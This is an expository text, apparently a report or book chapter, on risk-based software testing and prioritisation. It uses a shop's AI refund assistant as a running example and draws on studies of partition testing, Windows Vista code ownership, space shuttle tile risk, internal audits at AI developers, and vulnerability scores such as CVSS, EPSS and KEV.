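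### Targeted testing against random testing

Testers also have to choose which inputs to try. In partition testing, they divide the possible inputs into groups they expect the software to handle alike and test some from each group. In random testing, they draw at random from all possible inputs. If all the inputs in a group succeeded or failed together, one test per group would be enough.

Groups are rarely that uniform. According to *STADS* (2018), Duran and Ntafos found in 1984 that partition testing did only slightly better than random testing. Hamlet and Taylor repeated the experiments with other settings and got similar results. This was unwelcome because dividing inputs into sensible groups takes much more work than drawing them at random.

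Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, worked out the conditions that decide which method does better. Suppose the assistant can receive 1,000 different refund requests, of which 900 concern open tickets and 100 concern reopened ones. Ten of the 1,000 cause a wrong payment, and the shop can afford ten tests. These are the chances of finding at least one wrong payment, if testers may draw the same request twice:

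| Location of the ten failures | Random | Five tests per group | Nine open, one reopened |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in reopened tickets | 9.6% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Same failure rate in both groups | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| All in open tickets | 9.6% | 5.4% | 9.6% |

Running five tests per group gives reopened tickets half the tests, although they make up only a tenth of requests. This helps a great deal if reopened tickets fail more often than open ones and does harm if they fail less often. If the failure rates are the same, the grouping makes no difference.

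The shop doesn't need to be confident about where the failures are. If all the failures are in one of the two groups, running five tests per group beats random testing whenever the chance that they are in reopened tickets exceeds about 12%. A single earlier bug involving a reopened ticket might justify putting the chance that high.

Without such evidence, the shop can use proportional sampling, the method in the table's last column, which gives each group tests in proportion to its size. Testers only need to know the group sizes. *PSALM* (2025) cites a proof that this method is at least as good as random testing at detecting faults, however testers divide the requests into groups. The gain can be tiny, as the table suggests. The guarantee also doesn't account for severity, so a shop with a small group of very expensive requests may still want to test that group more heavily.

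In *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies*, Nair, James and colleagues (1998) defended partition testing and disputed some of the earlier conclusions against it. The comparison also depends on how long each method takes. In the most favorable case above, random testing would need 53 tests to match the 41% chance that grouping achieves with ten. If the shop could run the 43 extra tests in less time than it takes to define the groups, random testing would be the better choice. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* studies this trade-off between analysis time and errors found.

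For an AI system, this favors random sampling when a program can send thousands of prompts and check the answers. Grouping is more valuable when each test needs an expert or a paid participant. But the groups will be less uniform than in ordinary software, because a model may handle one request correctly and fail on a slight rewording, so testers should try several inputs from each group.

### Choosing items inside a neural network

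Most of this carries over to the software around a model, because the refund tool, the filter and the retrieval code consist of files with owners and change histories. In April 2026 ISTQB, the international software-testing certification body, released its *CTAI Syllabus v2.0*, which accordingly applies conventional testing to the non-AI parts of a machine-learning system.

The model itself has no such files. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large set of numbers, and a single answer can depend on many of them, so developers usually can't trace a wrong refund decision to one part of the network and log a bug against it. Retraining can also change numbers throughout the network, so a part that had few bugs before might have more afterward.

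ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) treats the whole model as one item for testing and uses unit tests, which examine small pieces of software, for the code beneath it. It separately lists the model, the data, the inputs, the outputs, the system's decisions and the development process as places to look for risks. A team that gave the model only one row in its scoring table could not use the table to decide which of the model's many possible failures to look for first.

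ISTQB acknowledges there is no standard way to categorize machine-learning risks. As one option, it suggests dividing them by stage of work into development, input data and the finished model. This division helps a developer, who can look for unrepresentative training data and replace it. It is less useful to the shop, which rents its model and can't inspect the training data.

Items can also be kinds of behavior. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software*, uses six:

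- factual errors and omissions
- harmful advice, or advice outside the product's purpose
- privacy and security failures
- bias
- behavior that gets worse after an update
- deliberate misuse

Zhou assigns each category of defect to the layers where testers should look for it: the guardrails, the prompts and retrieval, or the surrounding application. Behavior with serious consequences, such as guidance that affects clinical work, gets the most testing. The team keeps successful attacks as permanent tests and reruns them whenever the model version, the prompts, the retrieval method or a large part of the document collection changes. Zhou illustrates the framework with an assistant for clinical research software. The example shows how to fill in the categories, but it doesn't establish that they lead testers to more defects than another list would.

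Unlike files, behaviors overlap. Zhou notes that one successful attack may produce both a false statement and a privacy breach. How finely a team divides behaviors can also distort the budget. Suppose the shop lists "wrong refund" as one high-risk item and gives it 60 hours. If someone splits it into three high-risk items (refunds to the wrong person, refunds that are too large and refunds paid twice), the total rises to 180 hours, although the assistant hasn't changed. The shop can avoid this by dividing the original risk among the new items before assigning hours.

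A third choice is to define items by use, such as claims for damaged goods, lost parcels and late deliveries. The shop could count each type in its customer records, sample tests in proportion to those counts, and then add tests where a mistake would be expensive.

*RiskBlend* (Srinivasan and Raphael, 2026) goes further and ranks individual inputs. Its example is a hospital that has retrained a model for predicting which patients will need to return to intensive care. The aim is to find cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Running the new model on thousands of records is easy, but a physician needs 10 to 15 minutes to check each prediction, so 200 hours would cover only 800 to 1,200 records.

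RiskBlend combines four signals: how close an input is to known failures of this kind, how far the predicted probability has moved, whether the prediction has crossed or come near the boundary between two answers, and how much similar training examples have changed. The first resembles a file's bug history and the others resemble churn, so the method uses some of the same kinds of information as code-based predictors without dividing the network into parts.

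Srinivasan and Raphael tested the method on four datasets with five types of classifier and four kinds of update. In all 80 combinations, it ranked the new failures earlier, on average, than the competing methods did. The classifiers worked on tables of data, such as bank and hospital records, so the result may not hold for a language model that writes free text and calls tools.

The shop could still use this idea when its supplier updates the model, by sending the same 1,000 requests to the old and new versions and having people check those where the refund decision changed. That would focus expensive human checking on new mistakes, but it would miss every request that both versions get wrong in the same way.

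## What the developer's organization reveals about where to test

Defect predictors that use code need files to measure and past bugs to train on, and the testing team has few of either. The team can still find out who built each component, whether those people still work for the developer, and how rushed they were. Such a fact is an organizational signal if it changes the estimated probability that a component has a defect.

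Melvin Conway argued in 1968 that organizations produce designs that copy their own lines of communication. Bacchelli's *Socio-technical Aspects in Software Systems* illustrates this idea, known as Conway's law, with two groups writing compilers. The group of five developers produced a compiler with five steps, and the group of three produced one with three.

If Conway was right, defects should be common where two groups needed to coordinate and didn't. At the shop, one team might maintain the document store and another the refund tool, with nobody responsible for what happens when a customer's ticket leads the model to call that tool.

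### The Windows Vista study

In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (2008), Nagappan, Murphy and Basili tested whether facts about an organization predict software failures. They studied the 3,404 binaries (compiled program files) of Microsoft's Windows Vista, which contained more than 50 million lines of code. They calculated eight organizational measures for each binary from code-change records and the company's staff database, then compared these with the failures users experienced in the first six months after release.

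The paper explains the measures with an invented company of 100 people. Three senior managers, AB, AC and AD, run organizations of 30, 40 and 30 people. Engineers have edited a file called A.dll 250 times, with 200 edits from AB's organization, 40 from AC's and 10 from AD's. A small group under ABCA, a manager two levels below AB, made 190 of those edits.

| Measure | Value for A.dll | Worse if |
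|---|---|---|
| Current engineers who have edited the file | 32 | higher |
| Engineers who edited it and have since left | 0 | higher |
| Number of edits | 250 | higher |
| Level of the manager whose group made over 75% of the edits | 2 (AB is level 0) | closer to the top |
| Size of that manager's group, relative to the senior manager's organization | 7 of 30, or 23% | higher |
| Share of edits from the owning organization | 200 of 250, or 80% | lower |
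| Share of the file's editors who are in the owning manager's group | 5 of 32, or 16% | lower |
| Organizations that made more than 10% of the edits | 2 | higher |

The fourth measure identifies the file's owner. If no small group made 75% of the edits, ownership passes to a senior manager, who may not know the code well enough to judge a risky fix. The number of engineers matters because every pair may need to talk, and 32 engineers form 496 pairs. Several of the other measures offset one another. For example, a file may have many editors, but most of them may have changed it only once.

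Nagappan and colleagues fitted a statistical model to a random two-thirds of the binaries and used it to predict which of the rest were failure-prone. They repeated this with 50 random splits, and also built models from five better-known kinds of data.

| Data used | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organizational measures | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Churn | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Dependencies between binaries | 74.4% | 69.9% |
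| Complexity | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |
| Test coverage | 83.8% | 54.4% |

The organizational model had both the highest precision and the highest recall.

The comparison uses data from only one product, and its random splits let the model learn from failures in the same release it was predicting. A tester deciding where to look before launch doesn't have those failures yet and would have to train the model on an earlier product, which could make it less accurate.

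The organizational and churn models overlapped, since both included the number of edits. A binary that dozens of engineers have edited is probably large, so flagging it may save testers little work.

The results are correlations, so they don't show that reorganizing the teams would have prevented failures. Difficult components may just attract more engineers. A tester can still use the correlations to decide where to look, as long as they hold in the new setting. Nagappan and colleagues estimated that a team of 30 engineers with three levels of management would be large enough for their measures. The shop's team is probably smaller.

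### Ownership in other products

Some of the same researchers then studied ownership in Windows Vista and Windows 7 in *Don't Touch My Code! Examining the Effects of Ownership on Software Quality* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, 2011). They defined a minor contributor to a binary as a developer who had made less than 5% of its changes. Binaries with more minor contributors had more failures, both before and after release, and so did binaries whose top contributor had done a smaller share of the work. A model that predicted defects from who had edited what became much less accurate when the researchers left out minor contributors.

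Knowing whether a component's developers worked at one site or several turned out to be almost useless for predicting failures, though many managers believe that distributed teams produce worse software. *Does distributed development affect software quality?* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, 2009) compared Vista components built at one site with those built across several and found a negligible difference in failures. The difference shrank further when the analysis accounted for the number of developers.

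Ownership also predicted bugs less well for individual files than for whole directories. Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka repeated the analysis on four major Microsoft products in *Code Ownership and Software Quality*. Their model for identifying files with at least one bug had a median precision of 74% but a median recall of only 38%. For directories, precision was 76% and recall 60%.

The link between code ownership and software quality is even weaker outside Microsoft. In *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality*, Gall, Devanbu and colleagues (2010) found the strongest link in Vista, a weaker one in the programming tool Eclipse and the weakest in the Firefox browser. They suggest that team size matters more than ownership in projects run more like open source.

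Foucault, Falleri and Blanc examined seven Java systems in *Code Ownership in Open-Source Software*. In the most favorable of their four analyses, fewer than half of the systems had a correlation above 0.5 between ownership and faults. Much of the correlation came from size. In one part of Eclipse, the number of minor contributors to a package had a correlation of 0.77 with its faults, but this fell to 0.47 once they accounted for the package's size. Size alone had a correlation of 0.84 with faults.

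Researchers have not settled why the results differ. *Code Ownership* (2024) lists studies on both sides and suggests that the way ownership is measured may matter, since some studies count a developer's changes and others count the lines they wrote. *U Owns the Code That Changes and How Marginal Owners Resolve Issues* (2023) cites a positive result from outside Microsoft, a study of nine open-source systems in which files were less likely to be defective if one owner accounted for more than 85% of the work.

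The official owner may also do little of the work. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Ownership and Contribution Alignment and Code Technical Debt*, Zabardast, Gonzalez-Huerta and colleagues (2023) followed ten components at a financial software company for three years. They measured how much of the work on each component came from the team responsible for it, and used an automated tool to estimate how much repair its code needed. At first, four of the ten components had cleaner code when the responsible team did more of the work. After the company split the team in two, three components fitted this pattern and five showed the opposite.

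Testers should therefore give ownership less weight if they have already accounted for a component's size. A large component with many minor contributors may be risky mainly because it is large. Ownership is more informative for a small component that many people have edited, such as the shop's refund tool.

### The space shuttle's tiles

The Vista model predicted which binaries would fail but not how serious each failure would be. A study of NASA's space shuttle considered both. Tiles on the shuttle's underside protected its aluminum skin from heat during reentry. After the Challenger accident of 1986, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and her student Paul Fischbeck used data from the first 33 flights to analyze the risk of losing tiles.

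*Risk Management for the Tiles of the Space Shuttle* (1994) describes their model. They divided the shuttle's surface into zones and estimated four probabilities for each:

1. A tile comes off because debris hits it or because the glue is weak.
2. Neighboring tiles come off after the first.
3. Hot gas burns through the exposed skin.
4. The burn destroys a critical system underneath.

The first corresponds to the defect probability, and the other three determine severity. Some tiles outside the hottest areas were among the most critical because a burn there could reach something vital, such as the hydraulic lines.

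Paté-Cornell also talked to the technicians who maintained the tiles. In *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, she reports that maintenance crews had found a few tiles with very weak bonds. A bond could be this weak if the glue dried before anyone pressed the tile into place. Such a tile could pass NASA's standard pull test and still come off in flight. The technicians earned less than machinists, so experienced ones often left for other jobs. They were also under pressure to prepare the shuttle quickly for its next flight, and at least one had spat in the glue to make it set faster, which could have weakened the bond.

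About 15% of the tiles accounted for 85% of the risk, so the average tile in this critical group was about 32 times as risky as the average tile elsewhere. NASA's rules called for a detailed inspection of 10% of the tiles before each flight. Choosing that 10% at random from all the tiles would cover about 10% of the risk, but choosing the same number at random from the critical tiles would cover about 57%. The researchers gave NASA a map of the critical tiles to help it choose which to inspect. They calculated that inspecting the bonds of those tiles and reinforcing the insulation that could break off and hit them would reduce the chance of a tile-related accident by about 70%.

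The facts about pay and time pressure applied to the maintenance crews generally, so they indicated that weak bonds were likely but not which tiles had them. NASA raised the technicians' wages, which reduced turnover, and used the map to prioritize inspections. It did not develop an effective way to test a bond without damaging it.

The study put the risk of a tile-related accident at about 1 in 1,000 per flight. NASA thought this was too high and hired a contractor to redo the analysis. The contractor counted tiles lost in flight instead of weakly bonded tiles. Only one tile had come off in 68 flights, so the estimate fell to 1 in 3,000. After two more tiles came off, the estimate returned to about 1 in 1,000. Weak bonds were the better signal because inspectors could find many of them before any tile was lost.

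In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up during reentry after debris struck its left wing at launch. The debris seems to have first hit the reinforced carbon on the wing's edge, which the study had mostly left out. The accident therefore supports the warning about loose insulation better than it supports the ranking of tiles, though Paté-Cornell considers it proof that NASA should have followed the recommendations.

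According to *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001), one NASA center managed the fuel tank that shed insulation, and another managed the tiles that the insulation hit. Part of this problem fits Conway's law, which holds that a system's design mirrors the communication structure of the organization that designed it.

### Signals at an AI developer

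An AI developer could look for seven signals: components without an owner, late changes, shortened test periods, staff departures, waived requirements, incident or whistleblower reports, and disagreement between teams. The available evidence for these signals comes from ordinary software, spacecraft, cars and medicine. None of the studies described here tested whether any of them predicts failures in an AI model, its safeguards or its tools.

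Among the organizational signs of where to test, the lack of a clear owner has the most evidence behind it, though the results are mixed. That evidence should apply best to the conventional code around a model. A safety filter that one team trained and another now adjusts may also lack a clear owner, but these studies didn't measure anything like it.

Indirect evidence supports testing late changes. Churn was among the better predictors in Vista, and Nagappan and colleagues cite earlier work in which large and recent changes contributed most to the risk of faults. A last-minute edit to the shop's instructions is easy to make and could affect every conversation. But the Vista churn figures cover the whole development period, so they aren't evidence that a change in the final week is riskier than an earlier one.

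The search formula partly explains the effect of shortened testing. Suppose the shop's estimated defect probability of 0.30 for the refund tool assumed that its developers had tested the tool for 100 hours and found nothing. If they had stopped after 50 clean hours, the probability should be 0.41, at the same discovery rate of 0.01.

Rushed code reviews are a less reliable signal of defects. Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, studied the Chrome browser and Qt, a software toolkit. They counted reviews done faster than 200 lines an hour, changes that nobody discussed and changes that only their author approved. The apparent effect of these measures on defects varied between releases and depended on which other variables were in the statistical model. Models without review measures fitted the data as well or better.

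Staff departures were one of the eight Vista measures, all of which helped to explain failures, but Nagappan and colleagues don't give them a separate accuracy figure. Turnover is also normal. On average, 31 engineers worked on each Vista binary that had shipped before, and only two of them had edited it for Windows Server 2003. So a developer would need to look for unusual losses, such as the departure of everyone who understood how a filter was trained.

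The evidence for using waived requirements to decide where to test is weaker. In Chrome and Qt, changes that only their author approved had no direct relationship with later defects. On the space shuttle, people grew used to a warning. NASA had mapped debris hits on each of the 33 flights in the tile study, and the shuttle kept flying. CAIB, the board that investigated the Columbia accident, later attributed the failure to heed the danger from foam to blind spots in how the shuttle program saw risk. One case isn't enough to tell how often a waiver leads to a failure.

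There is better evidence for using incident reports, because past defects were among the strongest predictors in Chrome and Qt. But the number of reports depends on how willing people are to make them. Paté-Cornell describes an Australian database of problems during operations, reported anonymously by anesthesiologists, which contained 27 reports of severe allergic reactions and 20 of anesthetic overdoses. The analysts assumed that doctors reported 20% of the reactions but only 10% of the overdoses, and so estimated that overdoses were 50% more common. An AI team that files many reports may likewise be more open than other teams rather than worse at its job. None of these studies measured how well whistleblower reports predict defects.

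Reports also have to reach someone who can act on them. Firestone tires on Ford Explorers were bursting at an unusual rate, but Ford's warranty covered the car and Firestone's covered the tires, so neither company could see the full problem from its own claims. An insurer noticed the first signs in 1998. About 150 people died before Ford reacted. The shop and its model supplier could have the same problem, since customers will complain to the shop about a wrong refund, not to the supplier.

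Disagreement between teams can be a sign that one of them is overconfident. Before the Challenger accident, NASA's experts put the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while astronauts who had seen minor faults in flight believed the risks were much higher. Paté-Cornell and Dillon report that a 1995 analysis put the risk of losing the shuttle between 1 in 76 and 1 in 230. The commission that investigated Challenger also blamed poor communication for the decision to launch. But accident investigations don't count the many launches that go well despite disagreement.

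### What auditors can see

Outsiders can observe few of these signals. An internal audit function, which examines a company's controls and reports to its board, could see more. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, divide the information that auditors might use into four kinds: structural, such as organization charts; procedural, such as internal reports; operational, such as interviews and incident records; and technical, such as logs and code. The seven signals would probably appear in these places:

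| Signal | Where it would appear | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| No owner | Organization charts and edit histories | Managers and internal auditors |
| Late changes | Histories of code, prompts and models | Engineers, and auditors with technical access |
| Shortened testing | Schedules and test logs | Test teams, including outside testers for their own work |
| Staff departures | Staff records | Managers and internal auditors, with outsiders seeing some |
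| Waived requirements | Release approvals | The people who approve releases, and internal auditors |
| Incidents and complaints | Incident records and reporting channels | Support staff and auditors, with customers seeing some |
| Disagreement | Meeting notes and interviews | Participants, and auditors who interview them |

A company that builds on another company's model can check all seven signals for the parts it built, but for the model itself it mostly depends on what the supplier publishes. Test dates are one of the few signals that sometimes become public. For example, it is known that METR had three weeks to test GPT-5.

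Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of the model, of the systems around it and of the company's governance. Findings about the model become outdated fastest, because attack methods and the model itself keep changing. Governance arrangements change less often, so an auditor could reuse an ownership chart for several rounds of testing, but would have to check for late changes before each release. According to the paper, major releases are roughly 110 days apart, so an annual audit would happen only once every three releases.

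Giving auditors technical information makes an audit more reliable but also creates more opportunities for leaks. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving auditors different levels of access, having them work in a secure room, or limiting how long their access lasts. In-house auditors reduce the security risk but may be less independent than an outside firm.

The paper is a guide to designing an audit function, so it doesn't measure whether audit findings predict where defects are. It also found little evidence that outside checks of frontier AI companies yet extend to organizational controls. A company that starts such audits could check whether the findings predict defects by recording them before testing begins and comparing them with the defects testers find.

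### Turning a signal into hours

Paté-Cornell recommends Bayesian reasoning for interpreting warnings, which combines the original probability of a problem with how often the signal appears when the problem is present and when it is absent. In terms of odds:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the signal if the component is defective, divided by the chance of seeing it if the component is sound. Suppose a developer's records show that 4 of 10 defective components had no owner, as did 4 of 40 sound ones. The likelihood ratio for a missing owner is then 40% divided by 10%, or 4.

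If the shop uses this ratio and finds that nobody owns the refund tool, it can raise its estimate of the probability of a defect from 0.30 to 0.63. A probability of 0.30 means odds of 0.30 to 0.70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by four gives odds of about 1.71, which convert back to a probability of 1.71/2.71, or 0.63.

With this new probability, the best plan gives the refund tool 145 of the 200 hours instead of 113. About 21 of the extra hours come from the filter and 11 from the retrieval system. The defect probability has more than doubled, but the tool's hours rise by only 28% because returns diminish as testing continues.

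Moving these hours reduces expected losses by about $3,400 if the signal is as informative as the shop thinks, but increases them by about $2,400 if the signal is meaningless and the original defect probability of 0.30 was right. The mixed results on ownership suggest using a smaller ratio. With a ratio of 1.5, the defect probability rises to 0.39, the refund tool gets 125 hours, and expected losses fall by only about $300.

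With the 40% and 10% rates, there is a 19% chance that the refund tool has no owner. If it has one, the defect probability falls to 0.22 and the tool's best share of testing time falls to about 100 hours. Averaged over both possibilities, finding out whether it has an owner is worth about $900 to the shop, or just under five hours of testing. That justifies a quick question to the developers, but a full day of interviews would be worthwhile only if it also covered other signals or components.

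The ratio is uncertain when it comes from few cases. If only two of the ten defective components had lacked an owner, instead of four, the ratio would be two and the defect probability 0.46. The ratio could also become less informative if teams started entering an owner's name just to avoid scrutiny.

A predictor's published precision can't replace this ratio, because precision also depends on how common defects are. The organizational model's published precision on Vista would mean it was about six times as likely to flag a failure-prone binary as a sound one if half the binaries were failure-prone, but about 25 times as likely if only a fifth were.

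Signals that have the same cause should not count twice. Suppose the refund tool has no owner and its main developer has recently left, and each fact has a likelihood ratio of four. Either fact alone would raise the defect probability to 0.63, and both would raise it to 0.87 if they were independent given whether the tool is defective. But if the tool lacks an owner only because that developer left, the second fact may add nothing, and the probability should stay at 0.63. Krutauz and colleagues found that changes nobody discussed tended to be in files with many past defects, so a tester who treated the lack of discussion and the past defects as independent evidence would exaggerate the risk.

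A signal that multiplies every component's defect probability by the same factor doesn't change how the shop should divide its 200 hours. If a rushed launch raises all four probabilities by a fifth, the best plan still gives 57 hours to the filter, 113 to the refund tool and 30 to the retrieval system. But each hour now averts a fifth more expected loss, so at $175 an hour the shop should be willing to pay for about 250 hours instead of 217.

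## Ranking known vulnerabilities

Organizational signals help a team decide where to search. Once testers have found flaws, the team also has to decide which to repair first, and computer security teams have long faced the same problem. Publicly reported flaws get numbers in a shared list called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), and few organizations can repair every listed flaw in their systems. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) cites research on hundreds of companies, which repaired a median of 15.5% of their open flaws each month. Attackers ignore most flaws. Of the 192,035 published by the end of 2022, security sensors had recorded attacks on only 6.4% since mid-2016.

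### Four ways to rank a flaw

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) measures severity from 0 to 10. An analyst rates how an attacker reaches the system, how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires and whether a user has to do something, such as click a link. The analyst also rates the damage to confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, give the formulas. In version 3, for a flaw whose effects stay within one system:

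exploitability = 8.22 × access × complexity × privileges × user interaction

impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A))

The score is the sum of exploitability and impact, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. Both are calculated from the analyst's ratings, each of which stands for a fixed number. Suppose any logged-in customer can trigger the shop's double refund over the internet, and the analyst rates the damage to integrity as low. Exploitability is about 2.84 and impact is about 1.41, so the score is 4.3, which counts as medium. The formula has no input for money, so with these ratings the score is the same whether the assistant can refund $20 or $2,000. Organizations can adjust scores for their own circumstances, but the public database supplies only the base score.

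CVSS base scores also leave out the likelihood of an attack, and they vary between analysts. Hellsten and colleagues describe a survey of 196 professional users who disagreed with one another and sometimes with their own earlier ratings.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Its developers train a statistical model on attacks recorded by sensor networks. Version 3, released in 2023, used 1,477 facts about each flaw, including its age, its vendor, whether exploit code was public and how often people mentioned it on Twitter. Scores change daily as these facts change, so people can manipulate a score by influencing some of the facts behind it.

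EPSS leaves out the damage an attack would do and the protections a particular organization has. Jacobs and colleagues also note that the sensors detect only attacks that already have a signature, and that they mostly monitor internet-facing systems. CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon group that maintains the rival system SSVC, calls the prediction process opaque and warns that the donated data behind it could disappear.

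The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA created in 2021 (SecurityWeek, *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*), lists flaws that attackers have already used. A listing is strong evidence of exploitation, but the catalog doesn't rank the flaws. It also misses many exploited flaws. KEV had 984 entries in August 2023, while Jacobs (2025), in *Introducing EPSS Version 4*, reports evidence of attacks on around 12,000 flaws every month. Cisco Talos' *Less panic patching, more precision* recommends combining several sources of evidence because KEV is incomplete.

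Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a decision tree. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) explains the version CISA designed. An analyst records whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, whether they would gain partial or total control, and how much harm this would do to the organization's mission and the public. The answers lead to one of four labels, from "Track", which means repairing the flaw on the normal schedule, to "Act", which means repairing it as soon as possible. SSVC doesn't rank flaws that share a label, and a huge number can share one. When Hellsten and colleagues applied SSVC to 659 records from a model of a power-grid network, 621 were labeled "Track".

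In June 2026 CISA ordered federal agencies to use a similar tree. Urgency now depends on whether the affected system is exposed, whether the flaw is in KEV, whether attackers can automate the exploit and how much control they would gain (CISA, 2026). Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports deadlines of 3 to 60 days, though the least urgent flaws can wait for the system's next major upgrade. VulnCheck's *CISA BOD 26-04* found SSVC data for only 45.8% of CVEs. For the rest, agencies have to judge for themselves whether the exploit can be automated and how much control it would give attackers, and they may have little time to do so. On Tuesday, October 27, DiMolfetta's *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (2026) reported a deadline two days away.

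None of the four instruments takes account of how long a repair takes. Suppose the shop knows of three flaws, with these invented estimates for the next 30 days:

| Flaw | Chance of abuse | Loss | Expected loss | Repair hours | Loss averted per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double refund | 50% | $4,000 | $2,000 | 2 | $1,000 |
| Planted ticket | 10% | $40,000 | $4,000 | 40 | $100 |
| Address leak | 4% | $50,000 | $2,000 | 10 | $200 |

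The address leak is the most severe, the double refund is the most likely to be abused, and the planted ticket has the highest expected loss. If developers have only 12 hours, they should repair the double refund and the address leak, which averts $4,000 in expected losses. The planted ticket would take more than 12 hours to repair.

### Which ranking finds the flaws attackers use

Jacobs and colleagues compared EPSS version 3 with CVSS using attacks that sensors recorded in December 2022. If defenders had repaired the roughly 15% of published flaws with the highest EPSS scores, they would have fixed 90.4% of the flaws that were attacked (recall), and 24.1% of the flaws they repaired would have been ones that were attacked (precision). Ranking by CVSS instead gave a recall of 33.5% and a precision of 6.1%. To reach a recall of 82%, defenders would have had to repair 58.1% of all published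 flaws using CVSS, but only 7.3% using EPSS. Repairing every flaw in KEV gave a precision of 53.2% but a recall of 5.9%.

The test favored EPSS because the researchers measured attacks with the same kind of sensor data they had used for training and included flaws that were already under attack. The sensors had recorded attacks on 12,243 flaws in six and a half years and on almost 8,000 in that one month, so many of the 8,000 had probably been attacked before.

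Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, ran a harder test in November. They used archived records to reconstruct each flaw's scores 30 days after publication, and excluded flaws already in KEV. They then selected the top 5% of flaws by each score and checked which flaws CISA added to KEV over the next 180 days.

| | Published March 17 to December 31, 2025 | Published January to March 2026 |
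|---|---|---|
| Flaws ranked | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Flaws selected by each score | 1,919 | 758 |
| Flaws later added to KEV | 40 | 11 |
| Of these, selected by EPSS | 16 | 3 |
| Of these, selected by CVSS | 5 | 4 |
| Of these, selected by neither | 21 | 6 |

A random 5% of the 2025 flaws would have included about two of the 40, so both scores helped, and EPSS helped much more. But most of the flaws that later entered KEV were on neither list. Even the EPSS list contained only one of them for every 120 flaws selected.

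The CVSS results depended heavily on how ties were broken. CVSS has only 101 possible scores, from 0.0 to 10.0, and thousands of flaws can share a score. In 2025, 241 flaws scored above 9.8 and another 3,743 scored exactly 9.8. That left 1,678 of the 1,919 places for the tied flaws, and Martinuz and Ceravolo filled them in order of publication. Breaking the ties differently could have changed the CVSS count from 5 to anything between 3 and 9, still well below 16.

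In early 2026, the CVSS count was 4, but the same choice among tied flaws could have made it anything from 1 to 5, enough to change which score looks better. All the tied flaws that made the list had been published by February 11. One published on March 11 was left off and later entered KEV. Choosing randomly among the tied flaws would have caught 2.6 on average, slightly fewer than EPSS. With only 11 flaws to find, the 2026 result is weak evidence about which score is better.

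Returns also diminished as the list grew. In 2025, the 384 flaws with the highest EPSS scores included eight that later entered KEV. The next 1,535 included eight more, and the next 1,918 only four.

Waiting for better information is also risky. CISA added 92 of the 2025 flaws to KEV by the 30th day and another 40 over the following 180 days, so a team that waited a month before ranking new flaws would have been too late for most of those CISA listed. However, early scores can change a lot. One flaw published in December 2025 had a CVSS score of 9.9 and an EPSS probability of 3.5% after a week. By day 30, the researchers were using a CVSS score of 8.8 from a different organization, which was too low for the list, while the EPSS probability had risen to 63.8%. CISA added the flaw to KEV in March.

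KEV is an imperfect benchmark. If attackers used a flaw but CISA never added it to KEV, the study counted the flaw's place on the prioritized list as wasted. The study also tested EPSS against additions to KEV within 180 days, although EPSS predicts attacks within 30 days.

### Why the scores disagree

Koscinski and colleagues applied CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and a research score called the Exploitability Index to 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. Agreement between the systems was close to chance. Only five flaws were in the top 100 of all four. More than half of the flaws fell in the top three CVSS score bands, while four fell in the top three occupied EPSS bands.

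They also found that fewer than 20% of the flaws that entered KEV had ever had an EPSS probability above 50% beforehand. That threshold is high, since the December 2025 flaw made the top 5% of the EPSS ranking with a probability of only 3.5%. Even a 3% monthly chance of attack, if it stayed constant, would become about a 31% chance within a year, which matters when a team plans to postpone a repair.

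We should expect some disagreement between the systems because they measure different things. Hellsten and colleagues found that EPSS correlated strongly with IronMiner, a Lockheed Martin score that also draws on evidence of attacks, but both correlated only moderately with CVSS. A team could therefore use EPSS to estimate the chance of abuse and decide for itself how large the loss would be. Averaging EPSS with CVSS would give a number that measures neither probability nor severity.

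EPSS has changed since these comparisons. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* reports that version 3 became slightly less accurate over two years. Version 4, which the fixed-budget study used, replaced it in March 2025, and the company released version 5 on June 15, 2026. Its *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that version 5 detects published exploit code better and produces probabilities that match observed attack rates more closely. On a measure of how well the model ranks exploited flaws above others, where random guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect ranking scores 1, version 5 scored 0.633 and version 4 scored 0.514 on the same data. The company builds the model and ran this comparison itself. Repeating the fixed-budget study with version 5 would show whether the gain extends to new additions to KEV.

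### When NIST stopped analyzing every flaw

All these rankings depend on somebody describing the flaws first. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used to try to add details, such as a severity score and a list of affected products, to every CVE in its National Vulnerability Database. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026). Its analysts processed nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind.

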